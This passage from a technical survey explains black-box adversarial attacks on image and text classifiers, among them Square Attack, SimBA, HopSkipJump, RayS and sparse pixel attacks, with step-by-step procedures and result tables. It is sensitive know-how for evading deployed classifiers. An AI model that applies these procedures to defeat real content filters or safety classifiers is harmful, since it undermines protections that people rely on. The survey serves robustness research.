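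An attacker can also learn a small search space from data. AutoZOOM does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. The attack changes those numbers. According to Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, AutoZOOM needed an average of 259 queries on CIFAR-10, while their own attack needed 322. But AutoZOOM's changes to the images were larger, with an average l2 size of 3.53 compared with 2.04.

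A learned space can also hinder the attack. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) gives a simplified example that alternates attack steps, each using eight NES queries, with steps of a diffusion model, which generates realistic samples by gradually removing noise. Each diffusion step pulled the sample back towards its original class, and the attack succeeded in only 10% of 100 runs.

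### Reusing earlier estimates

NES discards its estimate after each step and starts again, although the gradient has usually changed little. Ilyas and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between the gradients at successive steps. Their "bandit" attack, named after a family of methods for learning from limited feedback, therefore keeps a running estimate v and corrects it as it goes:

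1. It draws a random direction u and makes two queries, one with the image moved slightly along v + δu and one along v − δu, where δ is a fixed number.
2. If the first query gives the higher loss, it shifts v towards u. Otherwise it shifts v away from u.
3. It moves the image along v and carries v over to the next step.

Each step takes two queries instead of 100. In the full version, v also has only one value per colour for each 6 by 6 tile. The table shows untargeted l-infinity attacks on InceptionV3 with a limit of 10,000 queries:

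| Attack | Failures | Mean queries when successful | Mean queries on images that NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, reuse only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, reuse and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

On the images that NES could solve, the attack with reuse needed 30% fewer queries than NES. The third column doesn't show this saving because the attack with reuse also solved harder images, which raised its average. The full version did not always do better than NES. In l2 attacks on VGG16, another ImageNet network, it failed on 17.2% of images, while NES failed on 11.6%.

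### Keeping single changes that help

SimBA, an attack by Guo and colleagues, doesn't estimate the gradient. It picks a random direction from a fixed set, adds a step of 0.2 along it and keeps the change if the probability of the correct class falls. If the probability doesn't fall, SimBA tries subtracting the step, and if that fails too, it drops the direction. The first attempt often works, so SimBA averages only 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction.

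In the basic version of SimBA, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. SimBA never uses a direction twice, and the directions are all at right angles, so the l2 size of the change after T successful steps is 0.2 × √T. For example, 100 successful steps give a size of 2, and 400 give 4.

On an exactly linear model, SimBA would be no more efficient than random directions. If the derivatives follow a normal distribution, the change it produces after trying T directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 × √(T/d) with the gradient. At 1.5 queries per direction, SimBA is then about as accurate per query as NES. Any advantage on real networks must therefore come from something else, such as checking each change against the model's actual scores.

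The choice of directions also affects how often a step helps the attack. SimBA-DCT replaces single pixels with wave patterns that cover the whole image, starting with the smoothest eighth of them. The patterns come from the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. In a test on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, either adding or subtracting the step lowered the probability of the correct class for 98% of these patterns but only 73% of single-pixel changes.

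| Untargeted attack on ResNet-50 | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 98.6% | 1,665 | 944 | 3.98 |
| SimBA-DCT | 97.8% | 1,283 | 582 | 3.06 |

The wave patterns have a drawback similar to that of a coarse grid. In targeted attacks, SimBA-DCT used a median of 4,854 queries, compared with 7,038 for SimBA, but it failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while SimBA succeeded on all of them. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) tried to find better directions by extracting the main patterns from a collection of gradients. These patterns clearly beat single pixels but did no better than well-tuned wave patterns, which may be close to the best that one fixed set of directions can do.

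SimBA's lead over the bandit attack is less certain. Guo and colleagues ran the bandit attack with its default settings on ResNet-50 and reported an average of 5,251 queries and a success rate of 80.5%. Ilyas and colleagues had reported 993 queries and 90.3% for l2 attacks on the same type of network.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, also keep only the changes that help, but each change covers many pixels and uses the full perturbation budget. The l-infinity version works as follows:

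1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by the full budget ε, choosing the sign at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. At first it covers 5% of the image, which is 50 by 50 pixels for a 224 by 224 image.
3. Choose a random sign for each colour channel, and set the change to +ε or −ε throughout the square.
4. Clip any values that fall outside the valid range, then query the model.
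5. Keep the new square if the margin is the lowest so far. Otherwise go back to the previous image.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the model misclassifies the image or the attack reaches its query limit.

With a limit of 10,000 queries, the area of the squares halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 steps, and four more times by step 8,000, after which the squares are about 3 pixels wide.

The next table compares the Square Attack with the bandit attack and with SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient on successively finer grids. It shows the mean number of queries in successful attacks on ImageNet models with an l-infinity budget of 0.05, with failure rates in brackets:

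| Attack | InceptionV3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

The Square Attack needed a median of one query on VGG-16, so the random stripes alone fooled the classifier for at least half of the images.

### Why random squares beat gradient estimates

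Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker mainly needs the signs of the derivatives, as in the fast gradient sign method, and successful changes tend to use the full ε. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, a strong ensemble that includes white-box attacks, and found that 70.43% of the changes were exactly +ε or −ε. The Square Attack searches almost entirely among changes of ±ε. Each of its queries tests a change that it can keep, while NES uses 100 queries on faintly noisy copies of the image before taking its first step.

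The shape of the changes matters because many image networks are convolutional. Their first layer slides small filters across the image, and a filter responds most strongly when the change covers its whole window. If the filters are 3 by 3 pixels and the attack may change 36 pixels, a 6 by 6 square completely covers 16 filter positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle covers 14, and a 3 by 12 rectangle covers 10. A line one pixel wide covers none, and 36 scattered pixels usually cover none either. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square allows the largest possible response from the first layer, but their proof does not extend to the final classification.

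Their ablation on ResNet-50 tests the idea directly. Every version succeeded on all images, so the averages are comparable:

| Shape of each change | Signs within a colour channel | Starting pattern | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Random | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | All the same | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Random | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
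| Rectangle | All the same | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | All the same | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | All the same | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels makes the largest difference. But even changing scattered pixels with random signs took fewer queries on average than the bandit attack's 727, so part of the gain comes from changing pixels by the full budget and keeping the changes that work.

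The advantage is smaller under an l2 budget, where a larger change to one pixel leaves less for the others. The l2 version of the Square Attack has to remove the change from one window of the image before it can strengthen the change in another. On ResNet-50 with an l2 budget of 5, it averaged 616 queries and failed on 0.7% of images. The bandit attack averaged 939 and failed on 6.8%, while SimBA-DCT averaged 582 and failed on 12.7%. On the images where all three attacks succeeded, the Square Attack averaged 287 queries and SimBA-DCT 563.

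Random search also keeps working where gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST model on which PGD was known to stall under l2 budgets. With a budget of 2.5, the model still classified 36.0% of digits correctly after 100 restarts of PGD, but only 2.4% after one run of the Square Attack.

These results are for networks designed in 2014 and 2015, but the attack is still used. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence that alters the scores, describes the attack as very powerful and says that it needs only a few dozen queries. That figure applies to ordinary models attacked with fairly large budgets, not to adversarially trained ones like the CIFAR-10 model of Eykholt and colleagues, which the attack barely affected.

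### Choosing a few pixels

A sparse attack has to find a small set of pixels that are effective when changed together. CornerSearch, a score-based attack from 2019, begins by testing pixels one at a time. As Mahmood and colleagues describe in *Back in Black*, it ranks these single changes by their effect on the scores. It tries eight extreme colours for each pixel, so the ranking takes 401,408 queries for a 224 by 224 image before the attack combines any changes.

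*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) skips the ranking. Its attack starts with k random pixels in random extreme colours. At each step it restores some of them to their original values, changes the same number of new pixels and keeps the swap if the margin falls. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on. Influential pixels tend to stay in the set because removing them usually raises the margin, although the attack never measures a pixel's influence separately. Gradient-guided Random Search later added gradients to this procedure.

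Croce and colleagues tested it on two ImageNet models with 50 changed pixels, about 0.1% of the image. The table gives the percentage of images that each model misclassified after the attack, including those it got wrong from the start:

| Attack | Information used | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map attack | True gradient | 42.6 | 39.6 |
| Saliency map attack | Gradient estimated from scores | 49.6 | 44.8 |
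| PGD₀ | True gradient | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| PGD₀ | Gradient estimated from scores | 61.4 | 51.8 |
| CornerSearch, 600,000 queries | Scores | 82.0 | 72.0 |
| Sparse-RS, 10,000 queries | Scores | 98.2 | 95.8 |

The saliency map attack did better with an estimated gradient than with the true one, perhaps because the estimate comes from changes of a measurable size, while the true gradient describes only tiny ones. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled VGG-16 on every image the model had classified correctly, using an average of 171 queries and a median of 25.

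### Learning from past swaps

Sparse-RS picks pixels at random even after thousands of swaps have shown which ones matter. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) uses this history. It first generates an image of random extreme colours, which fixes the colour each pixel will have if the attack changes it, so the search is only over which pixels to change.

For each pixel, the attack counts how often it has been part of the changed set (n) and how often restoring it coincided with a rise in the loss, which here is lower when the attack is closer to success (a). It calculates

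s = (a + 0.01)/(n + 0.01) − 1

and adds s to the pixel's starting weight. For example, a pixel with n = 10 and a = 4 gets s = −0.60, while one with n = 10 and a = 0 gets s = −1.00. The first pixel has the higher weight, so the attack is more likely to keep it. When choosing new pixels, the attack also favours those whose random colour differs most from the original.

This estimate of influence takes no extra queries, but it is crude. The attack often swaps several pixels at once, and a pixel with no influence gets the same credit as an important one restored in the same step. Vo and colleagues still report that BruSLeAttack beat Sparse-RS within 10,000 queries. In one targeted example, it made ResNet-50 label a minibus as a warplane by changing 80 pixels. It had to change 220 pixels to do the same to a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches.

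### Testing every colour of one pixel

GreedyPixel changes one pixel at a time, in an order chosen using a surrogate model. For each pixel, it tests all eight combinations of +ε and −ε in the three colour channels and keeps the best one if it lowers the target model's margin. This takes eight queries per pixel, so one pass takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for a 224 by 224 image, as many as CornerSearch's ranking. But GreedyPixel keeps useful changes as it goes and stops as soon as the target model misclassifies the image.

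Wang and colleagues say that after one pass no change to a single pixel can lower the margin further. This isn't guaranteed, because a later change may alter the best choice for an earlier pixel. The claim holds only after a complete pass changes no pixels.

In tests, the attack had a limit of 20,000 queries and an l-infinity budget of 4/255 (about 0.016), less than a third of the budget in the Square Attack experiments. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, it succeeded on every image with an average of 1,997 queries. On ResNet-50, it succeeded on 60.0% of images with an average of 13,152 queries. The query limit is a likely reason for the lower rate, since 20,000 queries are enough to test only 2,500 pixels, or 5% of a 224 by 224 image.

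GreedyPixel had the highest success rate of the black-box attacks in both tests, but it didn't always use the fewest queries. On CIFAR-10, an attack that used a generator trained in advance succeeded on 99.5% of images with an average of 745 queries. The comparison doesn't include the Square Attack separately, so it doesn't show whether GreedyPixel or the Square Attack is more efficient under the same query budget.

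Wang and colleagues also compared GreedyPixel with BruSLeAttack, this time without an l-infinity limit:

| Model | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | BruSLeAttack, 10 pixels | 98.7% | 367 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | GreedyPixel | 100.0% | 318 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | BruSLeAttack, 50 pixels | 98.0% | 913 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | GreedyPixel | 99.9% | 980 |

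This comparison favours GreedyPixel, which had no fixed limit on the number of pixels it could change. At eight queries per pixel, it could change about 40 pixels with 318 queries and about 120 with 980, far more than BruSLeAttack. The results therefore don't show that GreedyPixel is better at finding a small set of influential pixels. Newer attacks that change few pixels include *STROKE* (2026), which uses structured occlusions.

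### Ranking words by deletion

Sparse attacks suit text classifiers because changing more than a few words can alter a text's meaning. A common way to find influential words is to delete each one in turn and measure how far the margin falls.

Suppose a sentiment classifier, which labels reviews positive or negative, receives "The plot was thin but the acting was superb" and labels it positive with a margin of 0.60. The figures below are invented:

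| Deleted word | New margin | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| but | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| acting | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| thin | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The other five words make almost no difference. The attack would start with "superb" and try replacements with a similar meaning, such as "fine", until the label changed. Deleting "thin" raises the margin, so replacing it with a synonym is unlikely to help.

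The ranking takes one query per word plus one for the original text, or 201 queries for a 200-word review. If the attack then tries ten replacements for each of the top five words, it uses only 50 more, so the ranking accounts for 80% of the total. Deleting larger pieces first can reduce the number of ranking queries, as a coarse grid does for images. If the review has 20 sentences of ten words each, the attacker can rank the sentences with 20 queries and then the words in the top two with another 20. But this method misses influential words in sentences that rank low overall.

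Deleting a word may affect the score differently from replacing it. Deleting "not" from "not good" may reverse the label, but "not" has no close synonym to replace it. The ranking can also miss words that duplicate each other. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word alone is enough for a positive label, deleting one barely changes the margin. Both words then rank low, although replacing both might change the label.

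## Searching along the decision boundary with labels alone

A label changes only when the input crosses the decision boundary. Most small changes to an ordinary image leave it far from the boundary, so queries near the original keep returning the same label.

Label-only attacks therefore start from an input that the model already misclassifies. This may be the original image with heavy random noise added or, in a targeted attack, a real image of the target class. The attack then moves this input closer to the original while keeping it misclassified, and succeeds once the distance is within the perturbation budget.

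### Measuring a distance and checking a point

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, break these attacks down into two operations. Both involve the distance from the original image x to the boundary in a direction θ:

g(θ) = the smallest r for which f(x + rθ/‖θ‖) ≠ c(x)

The first operation measures this distance by binary search between the original point and a misclassified one in that direction. Ten queries narrow the interval to 1/1,024 of its length, so if the misclassified point is 40 units away, they locate the boundary to within 0.04 units. If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search may find a crossing other than the nearest one.

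The second operation checks a single point with one query. Suppose the best direction so far reaches the boundary at a distance of 12. The attacker queries the point 12 units away in a new direction. If the model misclassifies it, the new direction is at least as good. The attacker doesn't learn how much better it is, so spending ten queries to measure the distance is worthwhile only when its actual value matters.

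### Four attacks that use random directions

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), relies entirely on checking whether the model misclassifies an image. It takes a small random step from the current misclassified image, moves towards the original and keeps the result only if the model still misclassifies it. It also checks n random points nearby to decide how far it can safely move. Given enough queries, its changes were about as small as those of gradient-based attacks, but finding small changes reliably took more than 100,000 queries.

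OPT replaces this random walk with gradient descent. The label jumps from one value to another, but g(θ) usually changes gradually as the direction turns, so an attacker can estimate its gradient. OPT measures the distance in the current direction and in n slightly different ones, θ + rᵢ, and combines the results:

δ = (1/n) Σᵢ (g(θ) − g(θ + rᵢ)) rᵢ

Patterns that bring the boundary closer get a positive weight, so adding δ to θ should shorten the distance. This method resembles the NES estimate from scores, but each value of g requires a binary search. OPT then tries steps of increasing size along δ and measures the distance after each one.

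Sign-OPT keeps only the sign of each difference, which takes one query. It checks the point at the current distance in direction θ + rᵢ and uses +1 if the model misclassifies it and −1 if not. This loses less accuracy than one might expect. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculate that with q random directions at right angles to each other, the squared cosine similarity between the sign-based estimate and the true gradient averages

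(1 + 2(q − 1)/π) / d

where d is the number of features. Exact derivatives in the same directions would give q/d. For large q, the signs therefore keep about 2/π, or 64%, of the squared similarity. Sign-OPT can make up the difference with 1.6 times as many directions, and at one query per direction instead of ten, that takes about a sixth of the queries.

HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, also uses signs but works directly on an image at the boundary:

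1. Find a boundary point by binary search between the original and a misclassified image.
2. Add n faint random patterns to this boundary image, one at a time, and query each result.
3. Add up the patterns that left the image misclassified and subtract the others. The total points roughly away from the boundary, into the misclassified region.
4. Move in that direction, starting with a large step and halving it until the model misclassifies the result.
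5. Return to step 1 with the new image.

Moving away from the boundary helps because a straight line back to the original then crosses the boundary closer to the original. For example, suppose the boundary is flat and lies 3 units above the original, and the current boundary point is 3 units up and 4 to the side, at a distance of 5. Moving 3 units further up and returning in a straight line gives a crossing 3 up and 2 to the side, at a distance of 3.6, where the minimum possible is 3.

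The attack must add the patterns to an input on the boundary, because further inside either region nearly all of them would get the same label. Where the boundary is flat, about half the patterns fall on each side, which makes the labels as informative as possible.

### RayS: flipping signs in blocks

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) is designed for the l-infinity norm, under which successful changes often move every feature by the full budget, so it considers only directions made of +1s and −1s. It starts with all +1s and flips the signs in each half of the image in turn, then in each quarter, each eighth and so on. Each flip takes one check, and the attack measures the new distance only if the check succeeds.

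The earlier four-pixel image shows how this works. It has a margin of 0.4 and a gradient of (0.1, −1.0, 0.5, 0.2). Assume that the classifier is exactly linear and ignore the limits on brightness:

| Flip | Resulting signs | Distance to the boundary | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | + + + + | 2.00 | |
| Pixels 1 and 2 | − − + + | never reached | No |
| Pixels 3 and 4 | + + − − | 0.25 | Yes |
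| Pixel 1 | − + − − | 0.22 | Yes |
| Pixel 2 | − − − − | never reached | No |
| Pixel 3 | − + + − | 0.50 | No |
| Pixel 4 | − + − + | 0.29 | No |

This takes about 36 queries, six for checks and ten for each of three distance measurements. The final signs match those the fast gradient sign method would choose with full access to the gradient. Liu and colleagues argue that, more generally, attacks like RayS gradually approximate the gradient's signs.

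The example also shows a weakness that they call gain cancellation. Flipping pixel 1 helps, but flipping pixels 1 and 2 together doesn't, because the harm from pixel 2 outweighs the benefit from pixel 1. Their attack tries to avoid this by using blocks that follow the pattern of the current direction instead of cutting the image into equal parts. It also replaces the all-plus start with a pattern based on the image's frequencies, which takes no queries to compute.

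RayS can expose defences that only appear to work. Chen and Gu found that some models with recent defences lost up to 28% more accuracy under RayS than under PGD, even though PGD can use the gradient.

### Queries per step and in total

Debenedetti and colleagues count the operations in one iteration of each attack. The last column below is illustrative and assumes 100 random directions (n), three step-size searches (m) and ten queries per distance measurement. The attacks' usual settings differ.

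| Attack | Checks | Distance measurements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | n + 1 | 0 | 101 |
| OPT | 0 | n + m + 1 | 1,040 |
| Sign-OPT | n | m + 1 | 140 |
| HopSkipJump | n | 2 | 120 |
| RayS | 1 | 1 if the check succeeds | 1 or 11 |

An attack with cheap iterations may need more of them, so the total matters more. Debenedetti and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and recorded how many queries it took for the median distance to fall to a set level:

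| Distance reached | Attack | Median total queries |
|---|---|---|
| l2, 10 | OPT | 9,731 |
| l2, 10 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 |
| l2, 10 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 |
| l2, 10 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | HopSkipJump | 3,591 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | RayS | 328 |

These figures date from 2023 and count all queries equally, although at least half of each attack's queries were flagged. OPT needed more than twice as many queries as the older Boundary Attack it was meant to improve on. OPT used 98% of its queries for distance measurements, while HopSkipJump used 93% for checks. The Boundary Attack's total is far below the 100,000 mentioned earlier because a distance of 10 is a fairly loose target.

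The two norms define different tasks, so the table doesn't show that RayS is five times as efficient as HopSkipJump's l2 version. Changing all 150,528 features by 8/255 produces an l2 change of about 12.2, which exceeds the l2 target, while an l2 change of 10 may alter a few pixels by much more than 8/255. Only the last two rows are directly comparable, and in those RayS needed about an eleventh of the queries. However, RayS is poor at finding very small changes, and HopSkipJump outperforms it when both have enough queries.

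RayS also measures distances more finely than ordinary image files allow. Its default precision is 0.001, but an image with 256 brightness levels per channel can't change by less than 1/255, or about 0.004. Debenedetti and colleagues found that restricting RayS to whole levels led to larger perturbations.

### Comparing directions without measuring them

RayS precisely measures the distance to the boundary along every improved direction, even early in the search when that distance is still far above the budget. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing two new directions with each other. The attack looks for any distance at which one direction causes a misclassification and the other doesn't. The successful direction must have the closer boundary, so the attack keeps it and uses that distance as an upper bound on its boundary distance.

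ADBA first tests both directions at the current best distance and drops both if neither works. If both work, it tries a shorter distance, and if both then fail, a longer one. The best distance to try is the median of the likely boundary distances. Each direction then has an even chance of succeeding, so if the two are independent, the chance that exactly one succeeds is

½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½

The attack therefore needs two attempts on average, each with two queries, or four queries in total. RayS needs about ten queries for one binary search. In the experiments, the version that uses the median averaged 3.4 to 3.9 queries per iteration. This average includes iterations that ended after the first two queries because neither direction was an improvement.

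The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images per model, an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Three of the six models are shown here, with median queries in brackets:

| Model | RayS: mean queries | RayS: success | ADBA: mean queries | ADBA: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 470 (295) | 100% | 198 (115) | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,244 (721) | 98.8% | 686 (273) | 99.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1,005 (414) | 98.8% | 629 (188) | 99.7% |

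ADBA is clearly more efficient than RayS in this comparison, but the absolute query counts don't carry over to other tests. RayS needed a median of 721 queries on ResNet-50 here and 328 in the 2023 measurements, even though the 2023 budget was smaller and so harder to meet. Networks with the same architecture can have different weights, and the two papers also calculate their medians differently.

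### Reaching a chosen class

RayS starts from an all-plus direction, which usually leads to some wrong label but may never reach the one a targeted attack needs. *GuidedRay*, by Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), concentrates on finding a direction that reaches the target label, then uses RayS's search to shorten the distance.

The attacker takes a real image of the target class, subtracts the original image from it and keeps only the signs of the differences. Because their sizes are discarded, the resulting direction may miss the target class. On ImageNet, these directions reached the target class at some distance in 10.1% of cases, compared with 0.5% for directions taken from images of other classes.

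GuidedRay therefore tries many variations of the target-class image, adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours, and derives a new direction from each. It tests each direction with one query, at the same l2 distance from the original as the altered image. If the model returns the target label, the direction works and the search can begin. Otherwise, GuidedRay drops the direction, even though it might have worked at another distance. On CIFAR-10, 200 diverse directions included at least one that worked in 98% of trials, compared with 73% for 200 similar directions.

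The next table gives success rates for targeted attacks within 1,000 and 5,000 queries. The l-infinity budget was 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet, where 0.2 allows quite visible changes. Bounce is a newer attack that, like HopSkipJump, estimates which way the boundary faces.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 | CIFAR-10, 5,000 | ImageNet, 1,000 | ImageNet, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.9% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
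| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| Bounce | 10.8% | 69.5% | 15.6% | 29.0% |
| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

RayS was the only attack not given a target-class image, but Yuan and colleagues report that GuidedRay kept a clear lead on CIFAR-100 when RayS received the same image. With 30 target-class images, GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet rose from 40.2% to 77.4%. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, GuidedRay succeeded on only 5.7% of images, and no other attack exceeded 1.3%.

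### Using the shape of the boundary

Another group of attacks uses geometry to decide where to query next. SurFree tries a series of directions chosen from the geometry of the boundary. It never estimates a gradient, so it doesn't need a large batch of queries before each move. CGBA estimates which way the boundary faces, using random patterns as HopSkipJump does, but then searches along a curve instead of a straight line.

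Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, explain the method. CGBA draws a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original image to the current boundary point, in the plane that contains the estimated direction away from the boundary. If D is the current distance and ψ is the angle between the old direction and the new one, the point on the semicircle lies at a distance of

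D × cos ψ

from the original. At 30 degrees this is 87% of D, and at 60 degrees it is half. Every point on the path is therefore at least as close as the current one. The attack finds a correctly classified point on the semicircle, then locates the boundary by repeatedly halving the angle between that point and the current one.

In the earlier example with a flat boundary 3 units above the original, the semicircle passes through the closest boundary point, so CGBA would reach a distance of 3 in one iteration, compared with 3.6 for the HopSkipJump step. That result requires an exact estimate of which way the boundary faces, and real estimates in high dimensions are poor. Targeted attacks are harder because the region of the target class may be narrow and sharply curved. The CGBA-H variant handles these cases better.

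### Momentum and smaller search spaces

Sign-OPT bases each move on its latest gradient estimate alone. ARS-OPT, by Xu and colleagues, adds momentum, a running record of earlier moves. It uses the record to predict where the search is heading, estimates the gradient at the predicted direction, and updates both the direction and the record. After T iterations, its theoretical error shrinks in proportion to 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof covers an idealized version of the attack and assumes that the distance g is a smooth, convex function of the direction, which needn't be true for a neural network.

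Xu and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the mean l2 distance after a set number of queries, so lower is better. Inception-v4 is a convolutional network and Swin is a transformer. QEBA is HopSkipJump restricted to a smaller search space, and ARS-OPT-S similarly restricts ARS-OPT's search to patterns of 56 by 56 pixels.

| Attack | Smaller search space | Inception-v4, untargeted, 2,000 | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 | Swin, targeted, 20,000 |
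|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | No | 44.5 | 11.7 | 19.5 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Sign-OPT | No | 48.2 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 9.9 | 20.0 |
| SurFree | No | 38.5 | 13.8 | 23.2 | 13.1 | 18.7 |
| ARS-OPT | No | 46.6 | 9.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| QEBA | Yes | 16.5 | 3.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| CGBA-H | Yes | 15.1 | 4.1 | 11.6 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| ARS-OPT-S | Yes | 25.0 | 3.9 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

On Inception-v4, reducing the search space helped more than adding momentum. QEBA, which searches a smaller space, reached less than a third of HopSkipJump's distance after 10,000 queries, while ARS-OPT, which uses momentum, did slightly worse than Sign-OPT in untargeted attacks. Momentum helped much more in long targeted attacks, especially on Swin. SurFree did better than HopSkipJump after 2,000 queries on Inception-v4 but worse after 10,000, so the better choice depends on the query limit. Xu and colleagues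 reduced the distances further in many tests by adding gradients from surrogate models.

Khine and colleagues reduce the search space with an autoencoder. Their attack, Latent Geometric Chords (LGC), runs CGBA's semicircular search on the compressed version of the image. Decoding the result directly would blur the image, so LGC decodes the compressed version with and without the alteration and adds the difference to the original image. Taking the difference cancels most of the autoencoder's errors.

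These are the mean l2 distances on ImageNet, with 200 images or image pairs for each test:

| Attack | ResNet-50, untargeted, 1,000 | ResNet-50, untargeted, 10,000 | ResNet-50, targeted, 10,000 | ViT, untargeted, 10,000 | ViT, targeted, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 40.0 | 4.7 | 69.6 | 4.3 | 65.0 |
| HopSkipJump | 29.0 | 4.7 | 21.6 | 4.6 | 10.7 |
| CGBA | 23.0 | 9.5 | 77.9 | 1.7 | 13.7 |
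| CGBA-H | 24.0 | 10.2 | 50.4 | 1.8 | 12.9 |
| LGC | 7.3 | 2.4 | 12.8 | 3.1 | 6.3 |

LGC did best except in untargeted attacks on the vision transformer (ViT), where CGBA's final distance was little more than half of LGC's. LGC needs an autoencoder trained in advance, which the other attacks in the table don't. When the compressed target image in a targeted attack no longer belongs to the target class, LGC adjusts it by minimizing a cross-entropy loss, which depends on class scores. If those scores come from the target model, the attack isn't label-only.

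The older attacks also rank differently in the two comparisons. After 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks, CGBA-H's distance was about a third of HopSkipJump's on Inception-v4 but more than twice HopSkipJump's on ResNet-50. The models, images and settings all differed, so neither result establishes a general ranking.

### Sparse attacks: restoring the original features

A sparse attack that receives only labels starts with a misclassified image that differs from the original in many pixels, because it can't rank pixels by how far they lower the margin. It restores some of the changed pixels to their original values and queries the result. If the model still misclassifies the image, those changes were unnecessary and the pixels stay restored; if the correct label returns, the attack puts the changes back. The pixels that remain changed at the end are the features the attack has selected.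 Lowd and Meek's spam algorithm undid changes to words in the same way.

The hard part is deciding how many features to restore at once. Suppose 1% of the changed features are essential and the attack restores a random group of g. The probability that the group contains no essential feature is about 0.99^g, so the expected number restored per query is about g × 0.99^g. This is about 9 for groups of 10, 37 for groups of 100 and only 15 for groups of 300. The best group size shrinks as the attack removes unnecessary changes, because the essential share rises. At 10%, groups of 100 almost never succeed, and groups of about 10 are best, restoring an average of 3.5 features per query.

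Two earlier attacks, Pointwise and SparseEvo, handle this differently. Pointwise restores features greedily. SparseEvo keeps a population of masks, each of which marks the features to leave changed, and improves them by an evolutionary search. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, make the group size a fraction of the features still changed, usually 0.1% to 0.4%, and form new groups after at most 32 tests. Their attack has three ways of ordering the restorations:

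- It can start with the features that have changed least.
- It can form random groups and start with those that have the largest average change.
- It can favour features that were often in successfully restored groups.

For the last of these, a feature that has been in *a* successful groups and *b* unsuccessful ones gets a score of (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2). A feature with three successes and one failure scores 0.67, and an untested one scores 0.50. The score is a rough estimate of influence from labels alone, and a high score suggests that the feature matters little. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning as the attack runs, picks the ordering and group size.

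The table gives the median share of colour values that remained changed. For an ImageNet image, 0.04% is about 60 values.

| Test | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50, untargeted | 2,000 | 0.24% | 0.26% | 0.04% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, targeted | 10,000 | 74.64% | 2.75% | 1.16% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, targeted | 20,000 | 65.64% | 0.70% | 0.34% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, targeted | 1,000 | 42.24% | 2.10% | 8.69% |
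| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, targeted | 2,000 | 22.36% | 1.81% | 0.85% |

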